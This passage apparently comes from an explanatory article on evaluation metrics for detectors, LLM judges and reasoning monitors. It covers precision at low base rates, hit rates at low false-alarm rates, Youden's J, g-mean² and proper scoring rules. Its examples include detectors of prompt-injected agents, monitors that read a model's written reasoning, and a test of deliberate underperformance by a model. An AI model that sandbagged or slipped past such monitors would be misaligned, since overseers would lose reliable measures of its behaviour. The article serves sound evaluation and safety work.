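People who handle alerts also care about precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive. For a base rate b, hit rate H and false-alarm rate F,

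precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests software that looks for AI agents acting on instructions an attacker has planted in their data. One detector had an AUC of 0.879. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and attacks made up 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each real one. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 80% if half of the cases were attacks.

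In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The type of negative case also affected the detector's precision, which ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the share of harmless cases that looked suspicious.

### Searching for rare cases

When positives are rare, a detector is usually practical only at a very low false-alarm rate. Neither d_a nor AUC shows how it performs there. Suppose three detectors all have group means of 70 and 50, and the root mean square of their standard deviations is 10. All three have a d_a of 2 and an AUC of 0.92, but they differ in which group is more spread out:

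| Standard deviation of negatives | Standard deviation of positives | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms | At 1% | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 | 6 | 0.06% | 5% | 73% | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 14% | 37% | 76% | 93% |
| 6 | 12.8 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 91% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean score of the negatives. In the first detector, that threshold is about 80, which few positives reach because they cluster around 70. In the third, it is 64, which is below the average positive score. The first detector does best of the three at a false-alarm rate of 30%, which is how all three can have the same AUC.

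If 100 of 10,000 cases are positive, each detector raises 99 false alarms at the 1% rate. The first finds 5 of the positives and the third finds 68.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues for reporting the hit rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. The paper studies attacks that try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. One such attack might always be right about 0.1% of people and guess about everyone else, while another might be right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same accuracy and a d′ close to 0, but only the first reliably reveals whether any particular person's record was in the training data.

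Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem with a real attack. It was right 60% of the time on groups of equal size, but it identified no training examples at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Among the 1% of cases that looked most like training data, it was right only 48% of the time. Its accuracy came from recognising records that were not in the training data, which is little use to an attacker.

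*PSA*, an online post, asks AI alignment researchers to report hit rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, leads with the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, because a false accusation of using AI can do serious harm. It notes that a detector can have a respectable AUC and still catch almost no AI-written text at that rate.

Van Calster and colleagues object to fixing a tolerable error rate in advance, because what is tolerable depends on the base rate and the other error rate. Results at a very low error rate can also be noisy. In a test with 1,000 negatives, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so the result depends on one or two unusual cases.

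Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic dealt with the noise by averaging over a range of false-alarm rates. To compare detectors of requests for help with biological weapons in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they used log-space AUROC, the area under the ROC curve with the false-alarm rate on a logarithmic scale, in this case from 0.1% to 10%. The stretch from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. In ordinary AUC, the whole range takes up only a tenth of the horizontal axis.

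Dividing the area by the width of the range gives a perfect detector a score of 1. The three detectors in the table then score 0.16, 0.40 and 0.68, and random guessing would score 0.02. These scores still depend on the range, which someone has to choose with the intended use in mind.

Choosing a detector by AUC can mean choosing the worse one when false alarms must be kept low. In an exploratory test in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), training a monitor for false-alarm rates below 10% lowered its AUC from 0.934 to 0.918, but raised its hit rate from 78% to 81% and cut its false-alarm rate from 8.7% to 6.7%. This kind of training is not reliable, however. A version aimed at a 5% false-alarm rate lowered the hit rate from 72% to 57%.

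### Estimating how common a behaviour is

AI developers often use an AI judge to label a model's responses so they can measure how frequently the model does something, such as breaking a safety rule. Nobody acts on the individual labels, so the judge's mistakes matter only to the extent that they change the total.

If the true share of positives is x, the judge will label a share y as positive:

y = Hx + F(1 − x) = F + (H − F)x

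Youden's J is H − F. It is 0 for a judge that can't tell the groups apart and 1 for a perfect one. Balanced accuracy, (1 + J)/2, gives the same information on a more familiar scale. Both depend on the threshold but not on the base rate. For the original 70/50 classifier, J is 0.68 at a threshold of 60 and only 0.16 at 80.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.6. With this judge, a model that is right 50% of the time would appear to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time would appear to be right 66%. The apparent gap is 6 points, which is the real gap of 10 points multiplied by J.

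Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for this reason that researchers should choose judges by J or balanced accuracy. In one of their examples, two judges labelled 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 76% | 57% |
| Acceptable responses flagged | 15% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
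| d′ from the two rates | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy because most responses were acceptable. Judge A has the higher J and d′, but the gap in J comes mostly from the judges' thresholds. If their underlying scores followed bell curves of equal width, neutral thresholds would give J values of about 0.62 for A and 0.58 for B. If B's threshold can be adjusted, that is worth trying before replacing B.

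J is less suitable when the behaviour is rare, as another example from Collot and colleagues shows. One judge catches 25% of positives and flags 2.5% of negatives, so its J is 0.225. A second judge catches 20% of positives and flags none of 800 negatives, so its J is 0.20. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge.

But suppose two models misbehave in 1% and 2% of 10,000 responses each. The first judge would flag about 273 and 295 responses, a difference of 22, but chance alone typically changes that difference by about 23. The second would flag about 20 and 40, a difference of 20, and chance typically changes that by about 8. The second judge is much better at showing which model misbehaves more, because false alarms don't obscure the few real cases. It would still be the better judge even if its true false-alarm rate were 0.37%, about the highest rate compatible with no false alarms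 in 800 cases.

Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations, in which choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. The simulated behaviours had rates from 1% to 50%, which means that few of them were rare.

Since y = F + Jx, a researcher who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true share as x = (y − F)/J. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Dividing by J magnifies any error in y or F, so the correction is unstable when J is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that the correction can't help if the judge flags nothing.

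The correction can even make a comparison worse if the judge is worse at assessing one model's answers than the other's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

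Gemma was 12.7 points behind on the raw judgements. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model brought the gap close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

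### Monitoring a model's reasoning

OpenAI tests whether a second AI model can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that the first one writes down. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released the code for its main measure, g-mean², which multiplies the hit rate by the share of negatives that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = H × (1 − F)

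A monitor that flags everything gets a g-mean² of 0, as does one that flags nothing. The blog post *CoT monitorability* explains why g-mean² suits the purpose better than F1, which combines the hit rate with precision. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of misbehaviour and 99% of good behaviour. Its F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves 90% of the time, but 0.66 by the post's formula for one that misbehaves 1% of the time (the post itself prints 0.33). F1 would therefore make the safer model look harder to monitor, while g-mean² is 0.98 for both.

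The same post points out that g-mean² gives some very different monitors the same score. A monitor that catches 64% of misbehaviour with no false alarms scores 0.64, and so does one that catches 80% but raises false alarms on 20% of good behaviour. In 10,000 cases, 100 of them misbehaviour, the first would catch 64 with no false alarms, and the second would catch 80 with 1,980 false alarms. Which is better depends on how harmful a miss is and how many alerts people can investigate, so the detection and false-alarm rates should appear next to g-mean².

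Some of OpenAI's tests add something to a prompt, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor detects its effect. In these tests, g-mean² is undefined if the addition has no effect, but random variation can make it look as if there is one. In a test of deliberate underperformance, g-mean² seemed to fall late in a model's training. Guan and colleagues then used one part of the data to select problems with a clear effect and another part to calculate the score. Late in training, too few problems passed the selection to give a reliable result, so the apparent fall had come from noise.

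### Acting on probabilities

Someone who has to act on a stated probability needs it to be calibrated, and neither AUC nor d_a measures calibration. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

The right kind of measure is a proper scoring rule, one that gives the best expected score to an honest probability. The Brier score is an example. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

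p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better, and the forecaster can reduce only the second term, which is zero when q equals p. For an event with a 70% chance, forecasting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, forecasting 0.9 gives 0.25, and forecasting 1 gives 0.30.

Log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

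Flores and colleagues explain the Brier score and log loss in terms of decisions. The Brier score is the average harm from errors when people act on the probabilities, with equal weight given to every possible balance between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. Log loss gives more weight to extreme balances. Critics in medicine object that these averages include thresholds no doctor would use, so Flores and colleagues offer versions that average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

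An improper measure such as accuracy can favour worse probabilities. In a test of the ADNEX model, the women had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the model, its Brier score and log loss improved, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. A developer who chose by accuracy would have kept the original probabilities, which were less well calibrated.

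But a proper score doesn't show how well the groups are separated. The classifier that gives every positive 0.6 and every negative 0.4 has the same Brier score, 0.16, as the one that is always 80% sure, although only the first separates the groups perfectly. Van Calster and colleagues therefore prefer to report separation and calibration individually, though they consider proper scores useful for comparing models on the same data.

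### What to report

Van Calster and colleagues list four essentials for a medical model: AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the probabilities in each group. For a study that reports d′, the following details would let readers check the value and judge whether it applies to their own decision:

- the formula, including which standard deviation is in the denominator
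- the scale of the scores, such as probabilities or log-odds, and any cap on extreme values
- the mean, standard deviation and number of cases for each group
- a plot of both groups' scores on the same axis, which would reveal unequal spreads, separate peaks or large numbers of tied scores
- the threshold, how the researchers chose it, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate there
- the base rate in the test and the one expected in use
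- a 95% interval for d′, and whether it allows for cases that come from the same source
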